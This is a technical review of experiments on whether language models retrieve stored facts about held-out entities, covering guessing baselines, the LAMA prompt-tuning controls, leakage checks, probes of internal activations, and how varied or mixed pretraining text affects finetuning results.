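If a model scores 14 percent on work cities, k is (0.14 − 0.137)/(1 − 0.137), or about 0.3 percent. Even with 50,000 held-out people, its standard error is about 0.2 percentage points, so such a score would be barely distinguishable from no knowledge. The correction hardly matters for the other attributes. Within each, every value is equally likely, so a guess is right only 1 percent of the time for majors and 0.5 percent for birth cities. Always giving the most common answer scores about 2.7 percent averaged over all six attributes, nearly all of it from work cities.

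The correction assumes that the model guesses as well as possible. A model that names cities at random has a lower B, and its k can be negative even if it has learned a few answers. For example, a score of 5 percent on work cities gives k = −10 percent. It is therefore worth comparing how often the model answers "New York" with 13.7 percent.

The baseline also depends on the scoring rule. Allen-Zhu and Li report some results for only the first token of an answer, and always guessing the most common first token is right 37 percent of the time for universities. In one of these tests, a small classifier read the model's internal activations before the biography had stated any attribute, and it got the university's first token right 38.0 percent of the time. Correcting for the baseline reduces this to 1.6 percent, so the raw score is little evidence of knowledge.

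An experimenter can also design the data so that a model can't score by guessing common answers. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes 400 invented people, no two of whom share a profession, a hobby or a salary. Salaries are whole dollar amounts between $25,000 and $425,000, deliberately not rounded, so a model gains nothing by ending every answer in "000". Unique values do create a faint clue, because a profession held by someone in the training set cannot belong to anyone held out. If half of these people were held out, a model that used this clue could roughly double its chance of guessing right, from only about 0.25 to 0.5 percent.

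Birth dates in bioS come close to this design. With 67,200 equally likely dates, the chance that none of the 50,000 training people has a particular one is

(1 − 1/67,200)^50,000 ≈ 0.475.

Roughly 48 percent of held-out people have a birth date that never occurs as an answer in finetuning. A model that could only repeat whole dates from the finetuning answers would therefore score at most about 52 percent on held-out people's birth dates. Allen-Zhu and Li's model, pretrained on five differently worded and ordered biographies per person, averaged 96.6 percent over the six attributes. Even if it made no mistakes on the other five, it must have scored at least 79.6 percent on birth dates, so it gave many correct dates that never appeared as finetuning answers.

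The model can still copy the parts of a date, since each month occurs in about 4,200 finetuning answers, each day in about 1,800 and each year in about 250. These answers teach the model what a date looks like, but not which month, day and year belong to Carlos. A total score below 52 percent, such as the 33 percent on birth dates after pretraining on single biographies, does not show whether the model can produce new combinations. Scoring the held-out people whose date occurs in the finetuning answers separately from the rest would show this. A general function should do equally well on both groups.

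### Predicting facts from other facts

Real facts are much less evenly distributed than those in bioS. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed how much this can distort a test on new facts. They tested BERT, an early language model trained to fill in missing words, on LAMA, a 2019 benchmark that measures what a model knows by having it fill in a blank, as in "Dante was born in ___". They used 34,039 LAMA facts in 41 relations, such as place of birth, manufacturer and official language.

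LAMA's original prompts were handwritten sentences. Because a clumsy sentence might fail to bring out a fact that BERT had stored, later researchers searched for better prompts, using a separate set of facts as training data. LPAQA collected and paraphrased sentences and kept those that worked best. AutoPrompt searched for any string of words that made the right answers more probable, and often found gibberish. Zhong and colleagues' method, OptiPrompt, directly adjusts the vectors that represent the prompt's words. It used 800 facts per relation for training and 200 for development. All these methods left BERT's parameters unchanged, and none of the training facts was in LAMA. For relations with only one answer per entity, such as place of birth, this also means that no entity was in both sets.

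Accuracy rose from 31.1 percent with handwritten prompts to 48.6 percent with OptiPrompt. Researchers had generally treated such scores as a lower limit on the factual knowledge stored in BERT, because they assumed that a prompt cannot learn one person's birthplace from another's. Zhong and colleagues tested this assumption with two predictors that use no language model.

The simpler predictor always gives the commonest answer for the relation in the training facts. It got 17.3 percent of LAMA right. The training answers for continent, for example, are 72 percent Antarctica. The other predictor is a naive Bayes classifier, which also looks at the words in the entity's name. For each possible answer o, it computes

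P(o) × P(w₁ | o) × P(w₂ | o) × …

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the words in the name, P(o) is the share of training facts with that answer, and P(w | o) is an estimate of how common the word w is in names that go with it. It returns the answer with the highest product. This got 24.6 percent right overall, and far more on some relations:

| Relation | Commonest answer | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| All relations | 17.3 | 24.6 |
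| Member of | 2.2 | 59.6 |
| Manufacturer | 8.9 | 62.0 |
| Capitals | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The classifier apparently learned that anything with "football" in its name, such as the Ghana Football Association, belongs to FIFA, and that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala. It learned nothing useful about capitals, where nearly every answer is different.

These patterns exist in the data, but a prompt might not be able to exploit them. To test this, Zhong and colleagues replaced all of BERT's parameters with random numbers and optimised prompts for the resulting network. Because this network had no pretraining, every correct answer had to come from the prompt's training facts. On a slightly smaller set of facts, OptiPrompt scored 19.9 percent with the random network and 50.8 percent with the pretrained one. Finetuning all the parameters gave 19.8 and 51.9 percent. If B is 19.9 percent, the correction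 reduces OptiPrompt's 50.8 percent to 38.6.

A second control randomised only the vectors that represent words and kept the rest of BERT. After finetuning, this network correctly answered 50.8 percent of questions about what something is named after, while the fully random one answered 1.6 percent. The likely reason is that BERT's remaining layers can copy a word from the name, which is enough to produce an answer such as "Milwaukee" for Milwaukee Mitchell International Airport.

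AutoPrompt scored zero with the fully random network, but it still exploited common answers with the pretrained BERT. For six relations, it found a prompt that produced the most common training answer more than 95 percent of the time. One of these prompts made BERT answer "bishop" for everyone in the benchmark whose position it asked about. Even a small change in wording can shift BERT toward a common answer. Inserting "a" into "has the position of ___" raised the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5 to 50.9 percent, although only 27.3 percent of the people were bishops.

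Finally, the researchers sorted LAMA into easy and hard facts. A fact was easy if the naive Bayes classifier got it right, or if a finetuned BERT did so with either its word vectors or all its parameters randomised. All other facts were hard.

| Facts | Handwritten | LPAQA | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (10,546) | 41.5 | 47.0 | 68.2 | 75.6 |
| Hard (23,493) | 24.3 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 33.0 |
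| All | 31.1 | 34.1 | 42.2 | 48.6 |

AutoPrompt improved on the handwritten prompts by 26.7 points on easy facts but by only 2.4 on hard ones, so most of its apparent gain in knowledge probably came from the training facts. OptiPrompt beat AutoPrompt by similar margins on both groups, which suggests it was better both at exploiting the training facts and at retrieving what BERT had stored.

The sorting is useful for comparing methods, but it does not identify which facts a model knows. BERT may well have stored an easy fact, and the handwritten prompts, which had no training facts to learn from, got 41.5 percent of the easy facts right. A hard fact might still be predictable from the training data, because, as Zhong and colleagues point out, a better predictor might succeed. They also note that we cannot tell from a correct answer which strategy produced it.

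### Clues in names

A model can guess some answers from names alone, without any training facts, because pretraining teaches it which names are common where. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the example of a model completing "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may know where Lindgren was born, or it may have guessed from her Swedish-sounding name. They examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that researchers had often used to study how models recall facts. For 510 of them, the model probably relied on a shortcut, such as the sound of the name or a word that occurs in both name and answer. In a separate count, they found 365 facts about subjects so obscure that the model had probably not memorised them.

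In bioS, a model cannot use names to predict held-out people's attributes, because the program draws names and attributes independently. A few of the 50 or so training people with the same surname may come from the same city by chance, and a model could learn that coincidence. But it would not help with held-out people, whose birth cities the program drew separately. Dividing by entity therefore makes accidental patterns useless for held-out people, though a real pattern, like the link between Swedish names and Sweden, would work as well for them as for training people.

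When the entities are real people, asking about invented people is a useful control. Saynova and colleagues put generated names into several paraphrases of each question. If a model keeps giving the same answer about an invented person, it must be using the name or the wording, since it has no facts to recall. They counted an answer as consistent if it was among the model's three most probable answers for at least five paraphrases. In a held-out test, one could replace each real name with an invented one of similar origin and measure how often the model still gives the real person's answer, which estimates how much the names alone contribute to its answers.

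### Attributes that determine one another

In bioS, a person's employer determines their work city, and each employer has about 190 employees in the training half. A model can therefore learn every company's city from the people in that half. If it recalls from Carlos's name only that he works for United Airlines Holdings, it can answer that he works in Chicago. The correct answer shows that the model retrieved something about Carlos, but not that it linked Chicago to his name.

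The correction for guessing fails here because the employer always predicts the work city, so B is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. The two explanations give the same answer for every person in the dataset. Distinguishing them requires people who break the rule, so an experimenter could give one employee in twenty a work city other than the one where the company has its headquarters. If the model still answers with the headquarters city for such people in the held-out half, it is deriving the city from the employer.

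In Allen-Zhu and Li's bioS experiments, the dependence seems to have lowered scores rather than raised them. Work city has the weakest held-out accuracy of the six attributes. They explain that the employer usually comes earlier in the biography, so the model learns to predict the city from the employer and not from the person's name. Their classifiers of internal activations support this. With the basic biographies, a classifier reading the activations just before the major predicts the first token of the work city with 13.0 percent accuracy, slightly below the 14.8 percent it would get by always guessing the most common token. Accuracy is 69.1 percent just before the employer, when the model is about to name the company, and 100 percent after it.

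Presenting attributes in a fixed order can lead a model to store one as a clue to another, even if they were drawn independently. In a variant of bioS, the program drew the birth date and birth city independently. The order of attributes varied, except that the date always came before the city. Classifiers predicted the city much better once the model had read the date.

One entity's attributes can also determine another's. Suslov (2026), in *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model*, invented 2,000 people who live in pairs. Housemates share a city, a street address and a moving-in year, and each person's housemate is also an attribute. If one housemate were a training entity and the other held out, the finetuning answers would reveal every attribute of the held-out person except the birth year. Suslov therefore kept housemates together, in either the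 training set or the test set, when training classifiers to predict whether the model's answers were reliable.

### Held-out names and values in the training data

An experimenter can divide the people correctly and still put held-out names into the finetuning data. Suslov finetuned a model on 155,844 questions about the first 1,000 people and left out the biographies of the other 1,000. A third of the questions contained a false claim for the model to check, and the correct answer was "No." Suslov notes that some of these claims could use the names or values of held-out people. A training question might ask whether Ada Dalewood lives with someone from the held-out group.

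This leak is mild, because a denial does not state the right answer. At most it rules out one possibility and makes the name more familiar, but the second group is then not entirely new to the model. Taking the false values only from people in the training group easily prevents this. A leak in a true statement would be more serious, since it could supply the answer.

Searching the training data for the held-out names is necessary, but the result needs interpretation. *It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained entirely on synthetic text based on 52,183 Wikipedia articles. To test the models on other subjects, the researchers picked 600 articles outside this set. They searched all 77.9 million training items and found 298 of the 600 titles at least once. Including alternative titles raised the number to 360.

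These counts probably overstate the problem. Some of the most frequent matches are ordinary strings, such as "The 1", which occurs 87,597 times, and others are parts of longer names, such as "Mario Bros." A match may also appear without any facts about the subject. But exact matching would miss misspellings and descriptions that do not use the name. Long, unusual invented names reduce both kinds of error.

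### Settings chosen on the held-out entities

Allen-Zhu and Li reported the best of several runs on held-out people, which strengthens a negative result but can inflate a positive one. They tried a wide enough range of settings to make a simple oversight unlikely, but failure in every run does not prove that finetuning would fail with untried settings or methods.

The positive results reflect an earlier selection as well as the choice between two LoRA ranks. Allen-Zhu and Li compared 25 LoRA configurations on the held-out people and used two of the stronger ones for all later experiments. If 25 settings are equally good and their errors are independent, the best will score on average about two standard errors above the accuracy they share. With 50,000 held-out people, a standard error is at most 0.22 percentage points, so this selection would add less than half a point, which is trivial next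 to the 96.6 percent reported after varied pretraining. This calculation covers only luck in which people were held out. Two finetuning runs with identical settings can also differ because the examples come in a different random order, and holding out more people does not reduce that variation.

The risk is greater in small tests. In the main results, Suslov reports the best test score for each type of question across several training runs and stopping points. One type has only 28 questions, so one more correct answer raises accuracy by 3.6 points. The score for the simplest classifier comes from the end of its training, after 40 passes through the data, although results on a separate development set supported stopping after five. Suslov calls these scores retrospective selections and recommends choosing the stopping point independently. This can be done with a third group of entities used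 only for choosing settings.

### Entities absent from all training

A single measurement can estimate several kinds of guessing at once. In bioS, one could generate a few thousand more people with the same program, write no biographies of them, and ask the finetuned model the usual six questions. Because the model has read nothing about these people, any correct answers must come from common values, names or other regularities. Its accuracy on them gives a floor that can replace B in the correction. Unlike a B computed by hand, this floor includes the effect of patterns nobody has thought of.

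The floor is only valid if the absent entities are otherwise like the held-out ones, and if the model is tested on both after the same finetuning. A floor measured before finetuning could be too low, because finetuning teaches the model which answers are common. The floor also cannot rule out two of the explanations above. It does not account for leaked questions about held-out people, since nothing has leaked about the absent ones. Nor does it account for a work city derived from a stored employer, because the model has stored no employer for the absent people.

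With real entities, the floor can be surprisingly high. *It's All Training* asked a model what it knew about each subject, then used a stronger model to split each reply into single statements and check them against Wikipedia. The score is the share of correct statements among those Wikipedia supports or contradicts, excluding replies where the model declined to answer.

| Subjects | Declined to answer | Correct statements |
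|---|---|---|
| Among the source articles | 19.8 | 81.8 |
| Not among the source articles | 66.8 | 61.7 |
| Title never occurs in training | 74.2 | 55.2 |

Even for subjects whose titles never occurred in training, more than half of the statements were correct, although the 95 percent interval runs from 46 to 64 percent. The scoring method probably explains much of this. A reply may contain safe statements, such as that a person with a certain kind of name was a politician, and the model could decline to answer. The score also ignores statements that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts. Across all 600 subjects outside the source articles, these made up more than half of the statements in attempted answers, and Wikipedia supported only 27 percent of all statements. Short questions with one exact answer, like those in bioS, leave much less room for safe or uncheckable statements.

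A floor also applies to only one model. OLMoE, a model of similar active size trained on web text, got 77.5 percent of its statements right on the same 302 subjects because its pretraining text covered many of them. Invented entities avoid this problem if they are new. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) checked this by counting how often 1,000 names per relation, half real and half invented, occur in the Pile, a large collection of pretraining text. Depending on the relation, the median real name occurred between 112 and 1,989 times in the training portion, and the median invented name between 0 and 2 times. Where the median was 2, at least half of the invented names still occurred in the text, so it is safer to look up every name and discard those with matches.

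The table sets out which explanations remain after dividing the entities and how to control for them.

| Explanation for a correct answer | Does the division remove it? | Further control |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuning included a question about the same entity | Yes | Search for reworded copies |
| Pretraining included the question | No | Control all training text, or use new facts and test the model before teaching them |
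| The answer is common | No | Make values equally likely or unique, or apply the correction for guessing |
| The name suggests the answer | Only if the pattern is accidental | Draw names independently of attributes, or substitute invented names |
| Another attribute determines the answer | No | Include entities that break the rule |
| Held-out names or values occur in finetuning items | Not if they occur in questions about other entities | Search for names and aliases, and take false claims only from training entities |
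| The experimenter chose settings on the held-out entities | No | Choose settings on a third group |
| Some other regularity makes guessing easier | No | Measure a floor on entities absent from all training |

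## How the pretraining text determines the result

In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li reported that the same kind of finetuning can fail or succeed on held-out people, depending on how the pretraining text presents the facts. When that text had one biography per person, with the facts always in the same order, their models reproduced it almost perfectly. After full finetuning on questions about half of the people, the models also answered nearly every question about that half correctly. On the held-out half, LoRA finetuning averaged 9.7 percent accuracy at best, and full finetuning did slightly worse. With five biographies per person, each with its own wording and order, average accuracy on the held-out half was 96.6 percent.

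### One biography per person

The model scored 33 percent on birth dates and about 5 percent on the other attributes, so birth dates account for more than half of the 9.7 percent. Allen-Zhu and Li describe its accuracy on work cities as virtually zero, which is lower than it would have scored by always answering New York.

The likely reason is the birth date's position in the text. It always comes right after the full name, so when the model learns to predict the date, only the name identifies the person. When it predicts the birth city, it can also use the date. With 67,200 possible dates and 100,000 people, each person shares a date with only one or two others on average, and fewer than one person in a hundred shares both date and city with someone else. From the third sentence on, the model can therefore recite the biography correctly without using the name, but questions identify the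 person only by name.

The model gets only a third of the birth dates right, perhaps because recall depends on the wording of the biography as well as the name. Allen-Zhu and Li noticed that a classifier could predict the birth date from the model's activations more accurately after a phrase such as "was born on". The questions use other wording, and an answer counts only if the month, day and year are all correct.

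A later experiment with existing models partly supports the explanation from position. Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, invented 10,000 people and wrote one biography for each, with six facts in a fixed order. They trained models that already knew English on all the biographies, and then on questions about half of the people. In a shorter version from 2026, Zhang and colleagues give the held-out accuracy for each attribute, here in the order of the biography:

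| Model | Birth date | Birth city | University | Job | Employer | Blood type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9 | 47.8 | 21.7 | 19.1 | 16.4 | 31.3 | 35.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 9.2 | 17.2 | 7.5 | 6.6 | 3.1 | 19.7 | 10.5 |

Llama's accuracy falls with each successive sentence except the last, which gives the blood type. There are only eight blood types, so a guess is right about one time in eight. Pythia fits this pattern less well. It does better on birth cities than on birth dates, which come earlier, so position can't be the only thing that matters.

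Lack of capacity does not explain the failure. The largest model that Allen-Zhu and Li tried has about 6,800 parameters per person, while each person's attributes amount to roughly 47 bits, about as much as six typed characters. The model was trained on each biography about 1,350 times and still failed on the held-out half.

The finetuning settings also made little difference. For full finetuning, the researchers combined three learning rates, which set the size of each update, with two strengths of weight decay, which keeps parameters small. For LoRA, they varied the ranks of the corrections to the query and value matrices, which control how the model combines information from different positions in the text, and to the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors. A large correction to the embedding table helped, probably because questions look different from biographies, but no combination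 came close to solving the problem.

### Rewording and reordering

Text on the internet rarely states a fact only once. Allen-Zhu and Li imitated this with knowledge augmentation, which means stating the same facts several times in pretraining with different wording or order. They could write a new version of each sentence, so that "She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ" became "She originated from Princeton, NJ". They could also shuffle the six sentences, or replace every pronoun with the full name. These are the average held-out accuracies they report for bioS after finetuning with LoRA:

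| Biographies of each person | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| One, in the same order for everybody | 9.7 |
| One, in a random order for each person | 4.4 |
| Five with different wording, all in the same order | 41 |
| Five with the same sentences in different orders | 70 |
| Five with different wording and different orders | 96.6 |

All of these pretraining runs had 80,000 steps, so each biography appeared about 108 times when there were five per person and 540 times when there was only one. Each fact appeared about equally often in both cases, which means the improvement with five biographies must come from the variety.

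Changing the order of the facts helped more than changing the wording. Rewording alone keeps the same facts before the university every time, so the model can keep using them to predict it. If the university follows the birth city in one biography and the employer in another, neither is a reliable clue to it, but the name still is. Shuffling also puts more of the facts directly after the name. In five random orders, a given fact comes first at least once for about 60 percent of people (1 − (5/6)⁵ ≈ 0.60). But the model answered 70 percent of the questions correctly, so it must have learned to retrieve some facts that never came first.

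Average accuracy fell to 4.4 percent when each person still had one biography but the order of the facts differed from person to person. Allen-Zhu and Li say only that this reordering makes the facts harder to extract. A plausible explanation is that each person's facts still come in only one order, so the model can still predict most of them from earlier sentences, but no attribute reliably follows the name, because each comes first for only one person in six. If the model had correctly answered 33 percent of the questions about whichever fact came first, those answers alone would have given an average of 5.5 percent. The actual average was lower, so when the order was fixed, having the birth date in the same place for everybody must have helped too.

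Repeating the full name in every sentence also raised accuracy, which fits the same explanation because the repetition puts the name next to each fact. The trend was generally the same for the biographies written by Llama, although their wording and order already varied somewhat from person to person.

Rewording also helps models that have already had ordinary pretraining. *Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025) trains Qwen 2 1.5B and Llama 2 7B on invented biographies. Neither model could answer any of the questions beforehand. The paper's proposed training method worked better still on paraphrased documents. Researchers who want a model that can retrieve its facts now sometimes start from varied text. For example, *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) uses the format with five reworded and reordered biographies for people who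 are linked to one another.

Allen-Zhu and Li advise developers to have a small language model rewrite rare but important documents before pretraining. A small model that has not learned the facts can do this, because it only rephrases the text it is given. Even shuffling the sentences or translating them into French can help.

### Finding where the model stores a fact

If varied text works by tying facts to names, that link should be detectable in the model's internal activations. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this with two probes, small classifiers that read the pretrained model's activations before it has been given any questions.

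The position probe shows how early in a biography the model has a fact available:

1. Give the model a biography and stop just before one of the six attributes first appears, for example after "She had a professional role at".
2. Take the activations of the last layer at that point. For the smallest model, these are 768 numbers.
3. Train a linear classifier to predict an attribute from these numbers. It computes a weighted sum of them for each possible value and picks the value with the highest sum. The model's own parameters stay fixed, apart from a rank-2 correction to the embedding table.
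4. Do this for each of the six stopping points and each of the six attributes, which gives 36 accuracies.

When the model is pretrained on one fixed-order biography per person, the probe predicts the employer with about 2 percent accuracy at the earlier stopping points and 99.5 percent just before the employer's name. So the model has stored the fact in some form, but the probe can read it only after the model has processed the preceding sentences. When the model is pretrained on five reworded and reordered biographies per person, accuracy is close to 100 percent for all six attributes at the first stopping point, where the model has read little more than the name and none of the attributes.

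These figures are for the first token of each answer. The probe does worse on whole answers when they are long, as many university names are. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the later tokens of a long answer are harder to read from a single position.

In the query probe, the model reads only a person's full name, between a start marker and an end marker. The researchers then train a linear classifier for each attribute, as before, on the last layer's activations at the end marker. They allow a larger correction to the embedding table (rank 16) because the model has never seen a name standing alone.

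Across the different kinds of biographies, the accuracy of this probe closely follows the model's accuracy on held-out people after finetuning. The probe involves no question and no written answer. If finetuning had failed only because the model misunderstood the questions, the probe should have succeeded where finetuning failed, but it did not.

The probes may be too simple to detect facts that the model stores in a more complicated way, but more powerful probes did not find much more. Raising the rank of the embedding correction made little difference to either probe. For the position probe, Allen-Zhu and Li also added a LoRA correction to the main body of the model, without a significant gain. The agreement between the query probe and finetuning is less surprising than it may seem, because both make small changes to the same model and learn from only some of the people. The position probe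 is stronger evidence for the explanation, because it shows which sentences the model must process before a fact becomes available.

Varied wording does not remove every dependence between facts. In the variant of bioS where the birth date always came before the birth city, the university also came before the major, and the employer before the work city. In all three pairs, the first fact remained a clue to the second. Giving each person five such biographies weakened this dependence but did not eliminate it. An experimenter who varies the text therefore has to vary the order of every pair of facts, or the model may still score badly on some attributes.

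The problem remains for some attributes even in a model that reads in both directions, which should depend less on the order of the sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a BERT-style model for almost twice as long. It did well on birth dates and majors but poorly on the other attributes, even with varied biographies. Their explanation is that the easiest clue to a missing word is often the word beside it. "WA" is a strong hint for "Bellevue", so the model learns to connect the city with its state instead of with the person. Knowing the month doesn't help predict the day or year, and many majors are a single word, so the name is the best clue for these attributes.

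### Varied biographies of other people

Some people have many pages written about them and others have one. Allen-Zhu and Li imitated this with a second group of 100,000 people, called celebrities. Each celebrity had five biographies that differed in wording and order, while each person in the original group still had a single biography, in a random order.

After finetuning on questions about the celebrities, accuracy on the original group rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent, although that group's biographies were unchanged. With biographies written by Llama, it rose from 10.0 to 76.3 percent. Accuracy improved despite less training on the people in the test. Their biographies were now only a sixth of the total, so each appeared about 90 times over 80,000 steps instead of 540.

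When the pretraining text included the celebrities, probes showed that the model also stored the original group's facts more directly on their names, which may explain the result. Linking each fact to a name makes the celebrities' varied biographies easier to predict, and the model apparently came to store the original group's single biographies the same way.

The additional text helps more when it resembles the biographies in the test. Accuracy still improved, but by less, when the celebrities' sentences came in random order and the original group's did not, or when only the original group's biographies repeated the full name in every sentence. When the Llama-written biographies of both groups repeated the name, accuracy reached 82.2 percent.

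Replacing the celebrities with general text did not help. Allen-Zhu and Li used 16 gigabytes of Wikipedia articles and books, which made up half of the pretraining sequences. The model's English improved, but it still did poorly on questions about held-out people. This experiment does not show what happens with far more general text. The Llama model that Zhang and colleagues used was pretrained on vastly more, and it scored 35.9 percent with one fixed-order biography per person. But Pythia, also pretrained on general text, scored only 10.5 percent. Both models were also much larger than Allen-Zhu and Li's and were trained on a tenth as many people, so their scores can't be compared directly with Allen-Zhu and Li's.

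In *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, Xu and Chen (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, finetuning a simplified one-layer transformer has to cover enough of the relation templates, but not every stored fact. Relation templates are roughly the patterns of expression through which pretraining encoded the facts. On this account, finetuning on some people can make the facts about others available if pretraining encoded both in similar ways. That would fit the weaker effect of celebrities whose biographies have a different format, though the proof may not carry over to the many-layer transformers behind current language models.

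### Questions during pretraining

Allen-Zhu and Li also got high held-out accuracy from a single fixed-order biography per person by using mixed training, which adds questions about the training half of the people to pretraining. Each training sequence contained either only biographies or only questions and answers, and 80 percent of the sequences were questions and answers. The model then correctly answered 86.6 percent of the questions about held-out people in bioS and 77.7 percent in bioR.

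More practice on the biographies also cannot explain this result. Training on bioS used the same number of steps as before, and only a fifth of the text was biographies, so the model read each one about 108 times. Varying the biographies made little difference in mixed training, presumably because training on the questions already pushes the model to connect facts with names.

Allen-Zhu and Li tracked accuracy during training separately for the training and held-out halves of the people. The model first learns facts about the training people from the questions and answers. It then connects these facts to the same people's biographies, which is why it can recite their biographies sooner than those of held-out people. Making these connections teaches it to answer questions about held-out people, for whom it has only the biographies. The researchers compare this to studying to pass the test,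 since a human student would normally read the textbook first. In line with this account, a larger share of questions in the training text led to higher held-out accuracy, especially when the biographies were less varied.

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, got a similar result on a smaller scale. They were studying how to remove facts from models, so they first taught models facts about 10,000 invented people. They trained four versions of GPT-2, with 20 to 210 million parameters, on biographies of all the people and questions about half of them. The models soon completed the biographies and answered the training questions with close to 99 percent accuracy. Their accuracy on questions about the held-out people rose more slowly and levelled off at around 80 percent.

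This figure is not quite comparable with the 86.6 percent. Krishnan and colleagues scored answers with Rouge-L, which measures how much of the correct wording an answer contains in the right order, so a wrong city in the right state gets partial credit. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only exact answers. Scored that way, the replication would probably have fallen below 80 percent. The replication also used a tenth as many people, so the model had fewer examples of how questions relate to biographies.

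One sixth of the people in the replication had ten times as many biographies as the rest, with newly chosen wording. The model was quicker to learn to answer questions about them, but by the end of training its scores for all the held-out groups were similar. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that varied text matters much less in mixed training than in two-stage training.

To find out why mixed training works, Zhang and colleagues compared it with two-stage training in three existing models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters. With both methods, the models stored the biographies and learned the training answers, but mixed training gave much higher accuracy on held-out people. Llama scored 35.9 percent with two-stage training and 74.7 percent with mixed training, while Pythia scored 10.5 and 48.9 percent.

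For each held-out person, the researchers compared the model's late-layer activations just before a fact in the biography with those from a question about the same fact. They measured how similar the two were in the respects that matter for recalling the fact. When the similarity was below a certain threshold, the model usually answered wrongly. For jobs, the fourth fact in each biography, 76 percent of people were above the threshold after mixed training, but only 20 percent after two-stage training. Mixed training thus led the model to represent a fact in much the same way in a biography and in a question.

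They also traced this difference to the words the model relies on. They gave Llama either the whole biography up to the job, or just the name and the beginning of the sentence about the job, and trained a classifier to predict the job from its activations. After mixed training, the classifier was 81.6 percent as accurate with the short version as with the full one. After two-stage training, it was only 47.8 percent as accurate, so the model was relying more on the sentences between the name and the job. A question leaves those sentences out, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation.

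In the 2026 version, Zhang and colleagues also compared the question with a shortened biography. The difference between the two was much smaller, even after two-stage training. The facts that come before the statement therefore seem to interfere with recall more than the change from statement to question does.

### Whether storage or finetuning is at fault

These experiments show that a model can recite the held-out facts and answer the training questions, yet fail on held-out people because of its pretraining text. The original group had exactly the same biographies and test questions when the model scored 4.4 percent as when it scored 86.8 percent. The choice of finetuning group hardly mattered, so the improvement came from the other biographies in the pretraining text. An experimenter who had tested only the model that scored 4.4 percent might have concluded that finetuning on questions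 teaches only memorised answers.

Finetuning may have taught a general function even in the runs that failed. In the main experiment, the model gave the right birth date for a third of held-out people. A guess would almost never be right, so the model had evidently learned some way of getting from a name to a date. For the other attributes, the same finetuning may have taught it to look for facts at the name even though pretraining had not stored them there.

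Models can sometimes answer questions about facts they learned from unvaried text. Wu and colleagues' models did so after memorising facts by rote in a single fixed form. Each fact was a short, separate statement that began with the name, so the models had no earlier facts to rely on.

But finetuning can also be at fault. After their models had learned to answer questions about held-out people, Krishnan and colleagues tried to make the smallest model forget where some of these people worked by training it to make the correct answers less probable. Its accuracy on those questions fell below 20 percent. On questions about another held-out group, which it was meant to remember, accuracy fell by 25 percent, while its ability to complete that group's biographies fell by only 10 percent. When the researchers instead trained the model to reply "I don't know", it could still complete at least 98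 percent of the biographies of the people it was meant to forget. In these cases, the model could retrieve the facts before the further training, which made it worse at answering without erasing the facts to the same extent.

Applying the query probe to the pretrained model before finetuning can help tell these cases apart. If the probe cannot read the held-out facts from the names, a low score after finetuning is probably due to how the model stored them. If the probe can read them and the finetuned model still fails, the finetuning data or settings are the more likely cause. Another check is to pretrain a second model on varied biographies of the same people and finetune it in the same way. If the second model succeeds, the finetuning could teach a general function, and the first model failed because of its pretraining text.

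## What finetuning on a few entities changes

If pretraining has tied facts to people's names, finetuning on questions about some of those people can apparently teach a model to retrieve stored facts about the others too. Since 2024, several groups have studied how few entities this takes and whether the ability still works when the wording changes.

### One fact can be enough

Wu and colleagues ran their main experiment with memorised facts on the existing model Qwen2.5-1.5B. They used five relations with 100 facts each, and wrote each fact as a name, a meaningless symbol specific to the relation, and the answer. After 20 training passes over these facts, the model could give every answer from the name and symbol. They then finetuned it for one pass on 50 facts per relation, in a single ordinary wording such as "The author of ___ is".

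Accuracy on ten other wordings rose from 36 to 76 percent. Wu and colleagues describe this as accuracy on unseen facts, but an appendix gives nearly the same figure for a test on all 100 facts per relation, including those used for finetuning. The probability the model gave to the correct answer is clearer evidence. It rose from 18 to 79 percent for held-out facts in the wording used for finetuning.

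A score of 36 percent before finetuning is high for a model that had never been trained on these facts in words. This is partly because the scoring rule accepts an answer anywhere in the reply, so a model can score well by reciting memorised facts without using the question. Given only a name, the model produced the right answer almost every time, presumably by writing the symbol and then the rest of the memorised fact.

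To check whether the model was reciting the answer whenever it saw the name, the researchers followed the name with small talk, such as a question about the weather. Finetuning raised the share of these replies containing the right answer from 3 to 26 percent. In the same experiment, the score on new wordings of the real question rose from 38 to 75 percent. A good part of that 37-point gain may therefore be recitation. But the probability of giving the right answer immediately rose to 18 percent for the new wordings and stayed near zero after small talk.

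Small talk is also an easy control. Each invented name begins only one fact, so the model never has to decide which fact a question is about. A harder test would be to ask where someone studied when the model has learned only who her mother is.

The number of wordings mattered more than the number of facts. These are the accuracies on new wordings after ten passes of memorising and one pass of finetuning, averaged over the five relations:

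| Facts per relation in finetuning | One wording | Ten wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58.0 | 88.8 |
| 50 | 76.3 | 90.7 |
| 100 | 79.2 | 94.8 |

Finetuning on ten facts in ten wordings each gave an accuracy of 88.8 percent, compared with 79.2 percent for the same number of examples made from 100 facts in one wording.

For the author relation, Wu and colleagues reduced the training data to a single fact in a single wording and trained on it for eight passes. The model then answered correctly about all 100 books in that wording, and 76 percent of the time in new wordings. Llama-2-7B scored 81 percent on new wordings after the same kind of training. The tests covering all five relations used at least ten facts, so it is less clear that one fact would be enough for the other four.

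The symbol was necessary. When the model memorised names and answers with nothing between them, finetuning barely helped in the practised wording and did not help in new wordings. When an ordinary wording replaced the symbol, the model could learn a second wording but became worse at the first.

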